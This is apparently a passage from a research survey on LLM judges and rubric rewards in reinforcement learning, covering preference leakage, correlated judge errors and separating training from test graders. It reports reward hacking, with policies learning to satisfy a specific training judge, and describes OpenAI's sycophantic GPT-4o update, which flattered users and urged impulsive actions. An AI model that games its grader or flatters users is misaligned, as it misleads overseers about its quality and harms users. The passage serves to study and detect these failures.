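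Liu, Wang and colleagues propose DeepSeek-GRM for both reinforcement learning and evaluation, but their main results concern how well it picks the best answer on benchmarks. On one benchmark, where answers are objectively right or wrong, it scored 59.8 with a single run, lower than the 66.7 scored by a standard reward model built from the same base model.

In *Think-J*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) trained a reasoning judge with much less data. They started with 10,000 preference pairs and kept those that a judge got wrong at least once in three attempts. Further filtering for variety and accuracy left 707. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning for these, and the judge was trained to imitate it. In the next stage, the judge received a reward of 1 for a verdict that matched the recorded preference and a penalty of 0.5 for using the wrong format. Another part of the reward depended on the judge's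 rating of how much better one answer was. The researchers limited that rating to three levels because the judge tended to give extreme ratings during training.

Training on 9,832 examples raised a 32-billion-parameter judge's score from 86.5 to 90.5 on RewardBench and from 68.3 to 79.8 on RM-Bench, which tests whether graders notice small errors despite differences in style. The advantage over a standard reward model trained on the same data depended on the base model. On RewardBench, a trained judge scored 85.3 and the reward model 77.3 when both were built on a Qwen model, but with a Llama model the scores were 84.1 and 83.9.

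The training for DeepSeek-GRM and Think-J doesn't reward giving the right reasons, and Lai and colleagues found that such training can make wrong reasons more common. Readers therefore can't assume that a generative reward model's assessment explains its score.

Some graders write a rubric before judging. In *CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), one model compares two answers and writes a short list of criteria that distinguish them, and a judge applies the list. With a rubric writer trained on only 3,000 examples, an ordinary 8-billion-parameter judge chose correctly in 81.1% of the hardest RM-Bench cases, compared with 57.0% for DeepSeek-GRM. Because the criteria depend on the two answers, they can change from one pair to the next, so the method suits labelling preference pairs better than comparing many models on a common standard.

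### Asking a judge only about uncertain cases

*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combines a fast reward model with a slower but often more accurate reasoning judge. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, a leading standard reward model was right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, while DeepSeek-R1 as a judge was right 78.9% of the time.

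The reward model takes two answers together and estimates both the difference in their quality and how unlike its training data the pair is. If the second estimate is above a threshold, the strong judge decides which answer is better. The reward model still decides close calls between answers that resemble its training data, since people may disagree about those and a stronger judge would not help much.

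The estimated differences are enough to compute an advantage for each of $K$ answers to a prompt:

$$A_i = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}(r_i-r_j).$$

Suppose the reward model scores the first of three answers 0.4 above the second and 0.2 below the third. The first answer's advantage is the average of these differences, (0.4 − 0.2)/2 = 0.1. If the comparison with the third answer is uncertain, the system sends that pair to the judge. If the judge picks the first answer, its decision counts as a large difference, say 2, which replaces the −0.2 and raises the advantage to (0.4 + 2)/2 = 1.2.

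Sending the judge uncertain pairs produced more accurate preferences and better policies than sending it random pairs, for the same number of calls. The method is harder to use when comparing models in a results table. If one model's answers resemble the reward model's training data and another's do not, the reward model will decide most of the first model's comparisons and the judge will decide most of the second's. A difference between the two models' scores could then come partly from the graders.

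### Rubrics as rewards

The criteria in a benchmark's rubric can serve as a reward once a developer has a rule for combining them. Gunjal and colleagues used the weighted average in one version of their method. Its main risk is that a reply with a serious error can score higher than a correct but less complete one. On the bicarbonate question, a reply with the right dose but no explanation or warning earns 0.70. A reply that recommends 400 milliequivalents instead of 150 but meets every other criterion loses only 1.0 of the 5.3 available points and earns 0.81.

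In an evaluation, a reader can see from the separate criteria that the second reply has the wrong dose, but GRPO uses only the totals. If these were the only two replies in the group, their advantages would be −1 and 1, and training would make the wrong dose more likely. A judge that sees the whole rubric and gives one grade can treat the dose as decisive, which may be one reason that version did better overall.

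That version improved HealthBench scores by up to a relative 31% over training with a plain rating from 1 to 10. It also improved results by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test on which a program can check most answers without a judge. Rubrics written for each prompt did better than a fixed list of general criteria for all prompts.

When Gunjal and colleagues trained on HealthBench prompts, model-written rubrics led to scores of 35.9% with a reference answer and 32.0% without one. Plain ratings led to 31.7% when the judge saw the reference answer and 23.9% when it didn't. Both the rubric and the reference answer therefore seem to have helped.

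### AdvancedIF's benchmark and reward

AdvancedIF (He et al.) uses the same kind of rubric for its benchmark and its training method. The benchmark has 1,645 conversations with prompts and rubrics written by human experts, who kept only prompts on which a model had failed. An answer passes if o3-mini judges that it meets every criterion. GPT-5 scored highest, with an average pass rate of 77.9% across three types of task.

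The researchers needed far more rubrics for training than experts could write, so they fine-tuned a model on several thousand expert rubrics and used it to generate the rest for a separate set of human-written prompts. They then tried several ways of turning the judge's checks into a reward.

One of their examples asks for a list of hikes in the Ozarks and has seven criteria. A reply met six of them but did not italicise and underline the headings as requested. A reward based on the share of criteria met would give it 0.86, and an all-or-nothing reward would give it 0. The all-or-nothing reward, which copies the benchmark's rule, worked best. It raised the policy's average benchmark score from 51.4 to 58.1, while the share-based reward raised it to 53.6. The reported average for a mixture of the two is 55.7, but its scores on the three types of task average only 52.8.

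The all-or-nothing reward may have done best partly because the test used the same rule, as He and colleagues suggest. A different reward might have done best on a test that gave partial credit. On MultiChallenge, a public benchmark of long conversations that o3-mini also graded, the policy trained with the all-or-nothing reward improved from 37.4 to 40.3. On IFEval, where programs check whether the instructions were followed, it improved from 89.9 to 90.0, though there was little room for improvement.

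Strict scoring also magnifies a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of the criteria that an answer meets, and its mistakes are independent, a perfect answer to a seven-item rubric passes only

$$0.95^7 \approx 70\%$$

of the time. In a results table, a perfect model would score 70%. In training, the same mistakes would mostly just slow learning.

### What training can take from a rubric beyond its total

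Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, trained policies on 4,000 of HealthBench's 5,000 conversations and tested them on the other 1,000, using mainly Qwen3-32B as the grader. A random split keeps the test conversations unseen, but they come from the same source as the training data and have the same kind of rubric. The test therefore measures how well a policy has learned HealthBench's standard for a good answer, and a good result may not carry over to other medical questions.

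Instead of rewarding the total, Lan and colleagues sorted the criteria into five classes: completeness, accuracy, instruction-following, awareness of context and quality of communication. They trained on one class at a time. One argument for this is that adding up the classes makes the answers' scores more alike. If all the classes have the same variance and no two of them have a correlation above $\rho$, then

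$$\frac{\text{variance of the total}}{\text{variance of one class}} \le \rho + (1-\rho)\sum_m \beta_m^2,$$

where $\beta_m$ is the share of the weight that belongs to class $m$. With five equal classes and a correlation of 0.3, the total has at most $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 44\%$ of the variance of a single class. In the researchers' measurements, the variance was 0.10 for the total and between 0.16 and 0.20 for the classes.

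Training on one class of criteria at a time raised the test score from 0.556 to 0.576 for a 1.7-billion-parameter policy and from 0.762 to 0.788 for a 14-billion-parameter one, averaged over five runs. Lower variance may not explain the gain, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes any uniform shrinking of the scores. The researchers also point out that a policy rewarded for the total score can improve on easy criteria, such as completeness, without improving on accuracy. Training on accuracy alone for a while prevents this. The order of the classes also affected the results.

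*Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) goes further and uses rubrics to decide what a policy should practise. Before training, a language model sorts the criteria for science questions into six general skills, such as explaining causes and assessing evidence. Before each update, the policy writes four trial answers to a question and the judge grades them. These grades, combined with results from earlier questions, indicate which skill is weakest. If the policy rarely succeeds at that skill, the method steers four of the next eight answers towards the rubric's criteria.

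Users will not provide such help, so the method gives less weight to answers that the policy would rarely write without it. The weight is

$$\omega = \frac{P}{\tfrac{1}{2}P + \tfrac{1}{2}Q},$$

where $P$ is the probability of the answer without help and $Q$ its probability with help. An answer that is equally likely either way has a weight of 1, and one that the help makes nine times as likely has a weight of 0.2. The method also gives extra credit for progress in the weak skill, which the total might hide.

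The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model using gpt-oss-120b as the judge. They used a different judge, Gemma 4 31B, for the open-ended tests.

| Test | Before training | Ordinary rubric rewards | Training guided by skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | 64.5 | 69.4 | 71.9 |
| SQAv2 | 81.4 | 84.0 | 85.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.8 | 45.2 | 47.6 |
| RubricHub | 50.8 | 54.9 | 55.0 |

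The training questions came from RubricHub, and on the RubricHub test the new method had almost no advantage over ordinary rubric rewards. Its advantage was larger on the three other tests, which may mean that practising general skills helps with unfamiliar questions. The evidence for the separate parts of the method is less clear. On a set of 128 questions used during development, removing either the steering or the extra credit lowered the score from 55.4 to about 48.4, below the 54.3 for ordinary rubric rewards. Either the two parts work only together, or results on such a small set are unreliable.

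### One grading prompt for a test and a reward

SimpleQA is a benchmark of short factual questions with known answers. Its grading prompt asks a judge to compare a reply with the known answer and label it correct, incorrect or not attempted. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* used this prompt with the same dated version of GPT-4o for both SimpleQA scores and training rewards. The researchers, most of them from Alibaba's Qwen team, trained a Qwen3 reasoning model on 10,000 factual questions and 10,000 maths questions, and used the judge only for the factual ones.

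An evaluator can use the three labels to report wrong answers and refusals separately, but the training reward computed from them was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earned an average of 0.1, compared with 0 for admitting ignorance. This encourages guessing, even though the grading prompt distinguishes wrong answers from refusals. A developer who wanted fewer wrong answers could keep the prompt and reward refusals more than wrong answers.

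The new training method raised the model's SimpleQA accuracy from 18.9% to 28.3%. On AA-Omniscience, another test of factual knowledge, it raised accuracy from 16.1% to 18.6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded that test with a different prompt, so the model also improved under a grader other than GPT-4o. But the two tests also have different questions, so we can't tell from comparing the gains how much of the SimpleQA improvement came from using the same grader for training and evaluation.

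Using the same grader for evaluation and training is safer when the answers are known than for essays or advice, because the judge only has to compare two short statements. The researchers still warn that weaker judges may accept long, incorrect answers and lead to reward hacking.

OpenAI's documentation for graders, a commercial feature the company is retiring, covers both evaluation and fine-tuning. A customer could write a grading prompt once, use it to test a model, and then use the same prompt to produce the reward in reinforcement fine-tuning.

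### Whether to share a specification

One argument for using the same grader in both is that training should aim at whatever the evaluation measures. If a rubric describes what users need, training towards something else wastes effort, as the weaker results from AdvancedIF's partial-credit reward suggest. Expert rubrics are also expensive, which favours reusing them, and the criteria a model fails in testing show the developer what to work on next. Huang, Zhang and colleagues argue that most existing work makes too little use of rubrics in training, and He and colleagues recommend them for both training and evaluation.

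One argument for using separate graders for evaluation and training is that a published score has to be accurate in absolute terms, while a reward does not. If both graders use the same rubric, the evaluation will also miss whatever the rubric leaves out. In Scale AI's experiment, a second judge with the same rubric would not have detected the trained medical policy's decline in accuracy and relevance.

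Studies that share criteria do not always share the judge:

| Study | Criteria in training | Criteria in testing | Training judge | Test judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues, main medical experiment | Rubrics written by a model | Physicians' rubrics | gpt-4o-mini | gpt-4o-mini |
| He and colleagues | Rubrics written by a model | Experts' rubrics | Fine-tuned Llama 4 Maverick | o3-mini |
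| *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity*, SimpleQA | SimpleQA's prompt | SimpleQA's prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
| Huang, Zhang and colleagues, open-ended tests | RubricHub's rubrics | Each test's own rubrics | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 31B |

The arguments for a common specification mainly support using the same criteria for evaluation and training, which a team can do without using the same judge. Experts can write the criteria for both uses, and the team can then train with a cheap judge and test with a different one on new prompts. The team also needs some comparisons by people who have not seen the rubric to find out what the criteria miss.

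## When training labels and test scores come from related graders

Testing a policy on new prompts shows whether it has done more than memorise good answers to the training prompts. But a policy can learn what its grader rewards on one set of prompts and score highly for it on another, so the developer also needs to know whether the test grader is independent of the training grader.

Suppose a judge adds half a point to any answer that ends with a bulleted summary. During training on medical questions, the share of the policy's answers with such a summary rises from 20% to 90%. If the policy carries the habit over to history questions and the same judge grades them, its mean score there rises by 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 points, even if the answers are no better. In general, if training changes the quality of the answers by $\Delta q$ and the frequency of a feature by $\Delta f$, a grader that adds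 a bonus $c$ for the feature reports a gain of

$$\Delta s = \Delta q + c\,\Delta f.$$

New prompts do not change $c$. A second grader with a different bonus $c'$ gives a gain of $\Delta q + c'\Delta f$, so the two measured gains differ by $(c - c')\Delta f$. If the second grader adds only 0.1 for a summary, it gives a gain of 0.07 instead of 0.35, and the developer can see that something is wrong. If it also adds 0.5, both gains are 0.35 and comparing them does not reveal the problem.

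For its main check, *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) used the training judge to grade answers to held-out questions, and those scores rose along with the training rewards. The paper acknowledges that the judge had not yet been compared with people or with other judges. The gain extended beyond the training prompts, but the result doesn't show whether the answers improved or only suited the judge better.

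### Preference leakage

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured how much judges favour models trained on their outputs. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The researchers fine-tuned two student models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, separately on each set of answers. They started from versions of the students that had only been pretrained, because an instruction-tuned model might already have picked up another model's style.

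The students then answered the prompts in Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, and the three teachers judged the answers in pairs. The test prompts differed from the training prompts. The judges were not grading their own answers, so this is a separate problem from self-preference.

Let $w_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to model $i$'s student when it competes with model $j$'s student, and let $w_{ii}$ be the win rate the same student gets from its own teacher. The preference leakage score measures how far each teacher's verdict on its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' verdicts:

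$$\text{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w_{ii} - \bar{w}_i}{\bar{w}_i} + \frac{w_{jj} - \bar{w}_j}{\bar{w}_j}\right), \qquad \bar{w}_i = \frac{w_{ii} + w_{ij}}{2}.$$

On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student a win rate of 55.1% against Gemini's student, but Gemini gave GPT-4o's student only 36.8%, so each judge rated its own student higher. GPT-4o's figure was 9.15 points, or 19.9%, above the two judges' average of 45.95%. Gemini gave its own student 63.2%, which was 16.9% above that student's average of 54.05%. The score is the mean of 19.9% and 16.9%, or 18.4%. When two students are about equally good, the score is close to the difference between the two judges' win rates for the same student, which here is 18.3 percentage points.

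Li and colleagues later added Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Averaged over both benchmarks, the scores were:

| Teachers and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

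Two of the six pairs showed almost no effect. The score compares two judges, so it doesn't show which one is biased, and it misses any bias they share. Llama and GPT-4o might both have been unbiased, or they might have shared the same preferences. To help settle this, three people compared the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Measured against their votes, Gemini favoured its own students most, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama.

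The judges did not seem to recognise their students' answers. When Li and colleagues asked them to, they were right between 30% and 53% of the time, about as often as by guessing. But a small classifier trained to tell which of three students had written an answer was right 82.4% of the time, so the answers carried traces of the teachers. Some of these traces were in the style. When another model rewrote the answers in a neutral style but kept their content, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Neutral formatting lowered it to 9.8%. Leakage was weakest on mathematical questions and stronger on writing and programming.

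On comparisons that people had already judged, GPT-4 wrongly preferred answers from related models more often than it wrongly preferred the alternatives, by 17.8 points. Instructing it to be impartial and avoid self-preference did not help, leaving the difference at 18.3 points. Correcting its verdicts with bias estimates from similar but separate examples reduced the difference to 7.3 points.

### How relatedness and training method affect leakage

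For one student, Mistral 7B, and one pair of teachers, GPT-4o and Gemini, Li and colleagues varied the relation between the model that supplied the training answers and the judge:

| Source of the training answers | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers, new prompts | 22.3% |
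| Another model in the judge's series | 8.9% |
| A model in the same family but a different series | 2.8% |

The second and third rows show that leakage is almost as strong when a model learns from the judge indirectly. A Mistral model learned from the judge's answers, and the researchers then trained a new Mistral model on answers the first one wrote. Developers who train on public datasets may therefore use a related judge without knowing it, because a dataset's creators may have used a model that had learned from that judge.

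In the same-series test, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the different-series test, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro judged them. The second pair of judges is also weaker, and random errors pull win rates towards 50% and make judges look more alike. These errors may explain part of the drop to 2.8%.

The training method mattered as much as the relation. Fine-tuning on a judge's answers produced the 23.6%, while DPO on its preference labels produced 5.2%. In the DPO experiment, the students first learned from answers written by people. The models that later served as judges only chose between two existing answers to each prompt, so each label gave a student a single choice to learn from instead of hundreds of words of the judge's style to imitate.

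However, the 5.2% comes from one round of DPO on a fixed dataset. The experiment did not include reinforcement learning, which optimises harder against the grader and so could cause more leakage.

Mixing in other data reduces leakage but does not remove it. Li and colleagues replaced some of the teachers' answers with human-written ones or with answers from many other models. The leakage score rose as the teachers' share of the data increased from 10% to 70%, and there was no clear threshold below which leakage disappeared.

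### Autorubric's second judge

A developer can check for leakage in reinforcement learning by grading the trained policy with a judge that supplied none of the rewards. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which introduces an open-source framework for rubric grading, reports a small test of this kind. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 321 AdvancedIF prompts with expert-written rubrics and kept another 81 for validation. Gemini 3 Flash supplied the rewards and also graded the validation answers every five steps. The researchers then had GPT-5.4 mini grade the checkpoint with the highest validation score, which came from step 25.

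| | Gemini 3 Flash, the training judge | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score before training | 0.756 | 0.772 |
| Mean score at step 25 | 0.795 | 0.795 |
| Gain | 0.039 | 0.023 |
| Answers with a perfect score | Rose from 21 to 30 | Rose from 25 to 26 |

The gain was smaller under GPT-5.4 mini, as we would expect if the policy had partly learned to write answers that Gemini in particular scores highly. But both versions of the model wrote new answers for GPT-5.4 mini to grade, so the difference could come from the change of judge or from random variation in sampling.

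The gain of 0.039 was probably an overestimate. Rao and Callison-Burch used the same 81 prompts to choose the best of ten checkpoints and to measure its gain, so new answers would probably have shown a smaller gain even if Gemini had graded them. The sample is also small. The reported effect sizes imply a standard error of about 0.02 for each gain, so the difference of 0.016 between them could easily be chance, and GPT-5.4 mini's gain is not clearly different from zero. The researchers call the check inconclusive.

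A better test would choose the checkpoint using one set of prompts, then have both judges grade the same answers to a second set. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) comes closer. Every 20 training steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another family grade the same answers to prompts unlike those in training. The researchers track the gap between the two scores and the share of criteria that the training judge credits but the stronger judge rejects. A widening gap suggests that the policy is learning to satisfy the training judge in particular, whereas a constant gap may only mean that one judge is more lenient. The researchers point out that the stronger judge is not ground truth either.

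### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

When people supply both the training signal and the test, they can also miss the same fault in both. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, completed on 25 April 2025, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

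The update combined several changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. It calls this an early assessment, and because the changes were introduced together, its account can't show how much the ratings contributed.

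Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and so did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. OpenAI judges such tests by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers shown side by side, and how they use the product. Thumbs ratings were therefore used both in training the model and in approving it. Even if the users in the A/B test had not supplied any of the training ratings, they could have liked agreeable answers just as much as the users who did.

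Some expert testers at OpenAI who spent time talking to the updated GPT-4o warned that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had no pre-launch evaluation that tracked it. With good test results and only vague doubts from testers, it launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision. It has since said that it will add sycophancy tests to its launch process and block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

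### Ways to separate the graders

If people label the training data, the simplest way to keep testing separate is to have other people do it. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of annotators who produced no training data. They came from the same vendors but did not take the screening test. Their preferences were similar to the first group's, and both groups strongly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3.

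The team also divided its training annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models were 72.4% accurate at predicting the preferences of annotators in the groups they were trained on, and 69.6% accurate for the group left out. They had therefore learned only a little that was specific to individual annotators. This kind of test can't detect preferences that most annotators share, such as a liking for long or agreeable answers.

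To save money when developing the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta first compared versions using scores from its latest reward models, which it also trained the chat models against. It had three annotators rate a set of answers to confirm that these scores followed human judgement. It also scored the chat models with a more general reward model trained on public datasets. A divergence between the two sets of scores would have been a warning, but Meta saw none.

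The later versions beat ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety when the developers' own reward models scored the responses. The developers suspected that this comparison favoured their models, so they repeated it with GPT-4 as the judge. The lead shrank, but the latest version still won more than 60% of the time. Human evaluators then compared the largest model with ChatGPT on a separate set of about 4,000 prompts. It won 36% of the comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%, which is a win rate of about 52% if ties count as half. The prompts differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the lead looked smaller with each grader that was further from the training.

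Recent research projects often train with one LLM judge and test with another, but the two may be closely related. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) used Qwen3-8B to supply the rewards and Qwen3-32B to grade the final policies. The larger judge did not influence training, but it belongs to the same series as the smaller one, and Li and colleagues still found some leakage between models related in this way.

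*QUBRIC* (2026) lost its test judge when Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4. It switched to Claude Sonnet 4.6 for later experiments and used it to regrade every model in each new table, including the baseline. One of those experiments varied the judge that supplied the training rewards and kept the test judge fixed. A training judge with 32 billion parameters gave results competitive with those of a 235-billion-parameter judge and a leading commercial model. This design can reveal when a policy does well only with one particular training judge, which may mean that judge shares preferences with the test judge.

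A test judge can also score answers without the training rubric. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) used two judges from different model families, which were given only the question, a reference answer and the policy's answer, and rated overall quality from 1 to 10. Training moved scores in the same direction under both judges. Such a judge can penalize faults the rubric omits, as the panel did in Scale AI's experiment when it preferred the untrained model's answers.

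Objective outcomes, where they exist, provide the cleanest separation between training labels and test scores. A warm tone doesn't change the result when a program counts words or runs code. In the experiment that added a bonus for self-praise to the reward, scores on a strict instruction-following benchmark fell by eight points, while Arena-Hard scores barely changed. However, objective tests cover only what a program can check, and a sycophantic model could pass all of them.

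For everything else, developers need regular checks by people. These work best when the people don't know which model wrote an answer or how the training judge graded it. They also need to be large enough. Suppose a person and a judge disagree on 20% of verdicts, and a developer wants to know whether the judge overrates the policy more after training than before. With $n$ human verdicts at each point, the standard error of the change is about

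$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.20}{n}}.$$

With 300 verdicts at each point, the standard error of the change is 3.7 percentage points, so a 5-point increase could be due to chance. Measuring the change to within 5 points either way takes about 600 verdicts at each point. Smaller checks are still useful for reading answers and noticing new kinds of fault, as OpenAI's testers did.

Developers can also combine several judges. In *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026), a plain average of the judges' scores was no better as a reward than the best single judge. A combination that gave more weight to confident judges and left out answers on which the judges strongly disagreed did better than any single judge on HealthBench and GPQA Diamond. But a team that trains with several judges has fewer left for independent testing.

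### Errors that different judges share

All of these checks assume that the second model makes different mistakes from the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this using 71 models' answers to four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they were from different companies.

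A judge that makes the same error as the model it is grading marks that error as correct. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine judges mark 39 models' answers as right or wrong without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own. After allowing for the models' accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65. The effect extended to models outside the judge's own family.

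Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out what such correlations do to a panel. Suppose $k$ judges make errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\big(1 + (k-1)\rho\big).$$

The average of $n$ independent judges has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

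$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}.$$

Kohli had nine judges from seven model families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority choice of 100 people. The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items.

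Choosing judges from different families hardly helped. Errors were only slightly more correlated within families than between them, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different families. Some shared errors may be reasonable disagreements with the crowd on ambiguous sentences. But the panel was worth only 2.67 independent judges even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and only 2.0 on pairs of answers from RewardBench.

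*SynthAVE* (2026) reports slightly better results for labelling shopping data. Its 21 combinations of judge and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but the correlation was lower between model families (0.34) than within them (0.53), and the panel did better than any of its members. In that study, adding a new model family helped more than adding another prompt.

Newer judges have the same problem. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), Rao and Callison-Burch compared LLM judges with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. Despite the difference in design, when the decision model Jev was wrong and most confident, three LLM judges, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. More expensive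 models from the same companies also made these errors. Part of the overlap may come from a shared tendency to apply rating scales more strictly than people do.

We can estimate how much weaker this makes a second judge's approval. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a policy's higher score comes only from exploiting the training judge. A second judge would confirm a real improvement 90% of the time. If its errors were independent, it might confirm a false one 10% of the time, and its approval would lower the developer's doubt from 30% to

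$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.1}{0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.9} \approx 5\%.$$

If the judges share so many errors that the second confirms a false improvement 60% of the time, its approval lowers the developer's doubt only from 30% to 22%. Such false confirmations do happen. The policies that Liu and colleagues trained also misled GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. But GPT-4.1 was not fully independent, because the training judges had learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model. A second judge is more useful when it disagrees. With the same numbers, its failure to confirm the improvement raises the developer's doubt from 30% to 63%, which is a good reason to have people read the answers.
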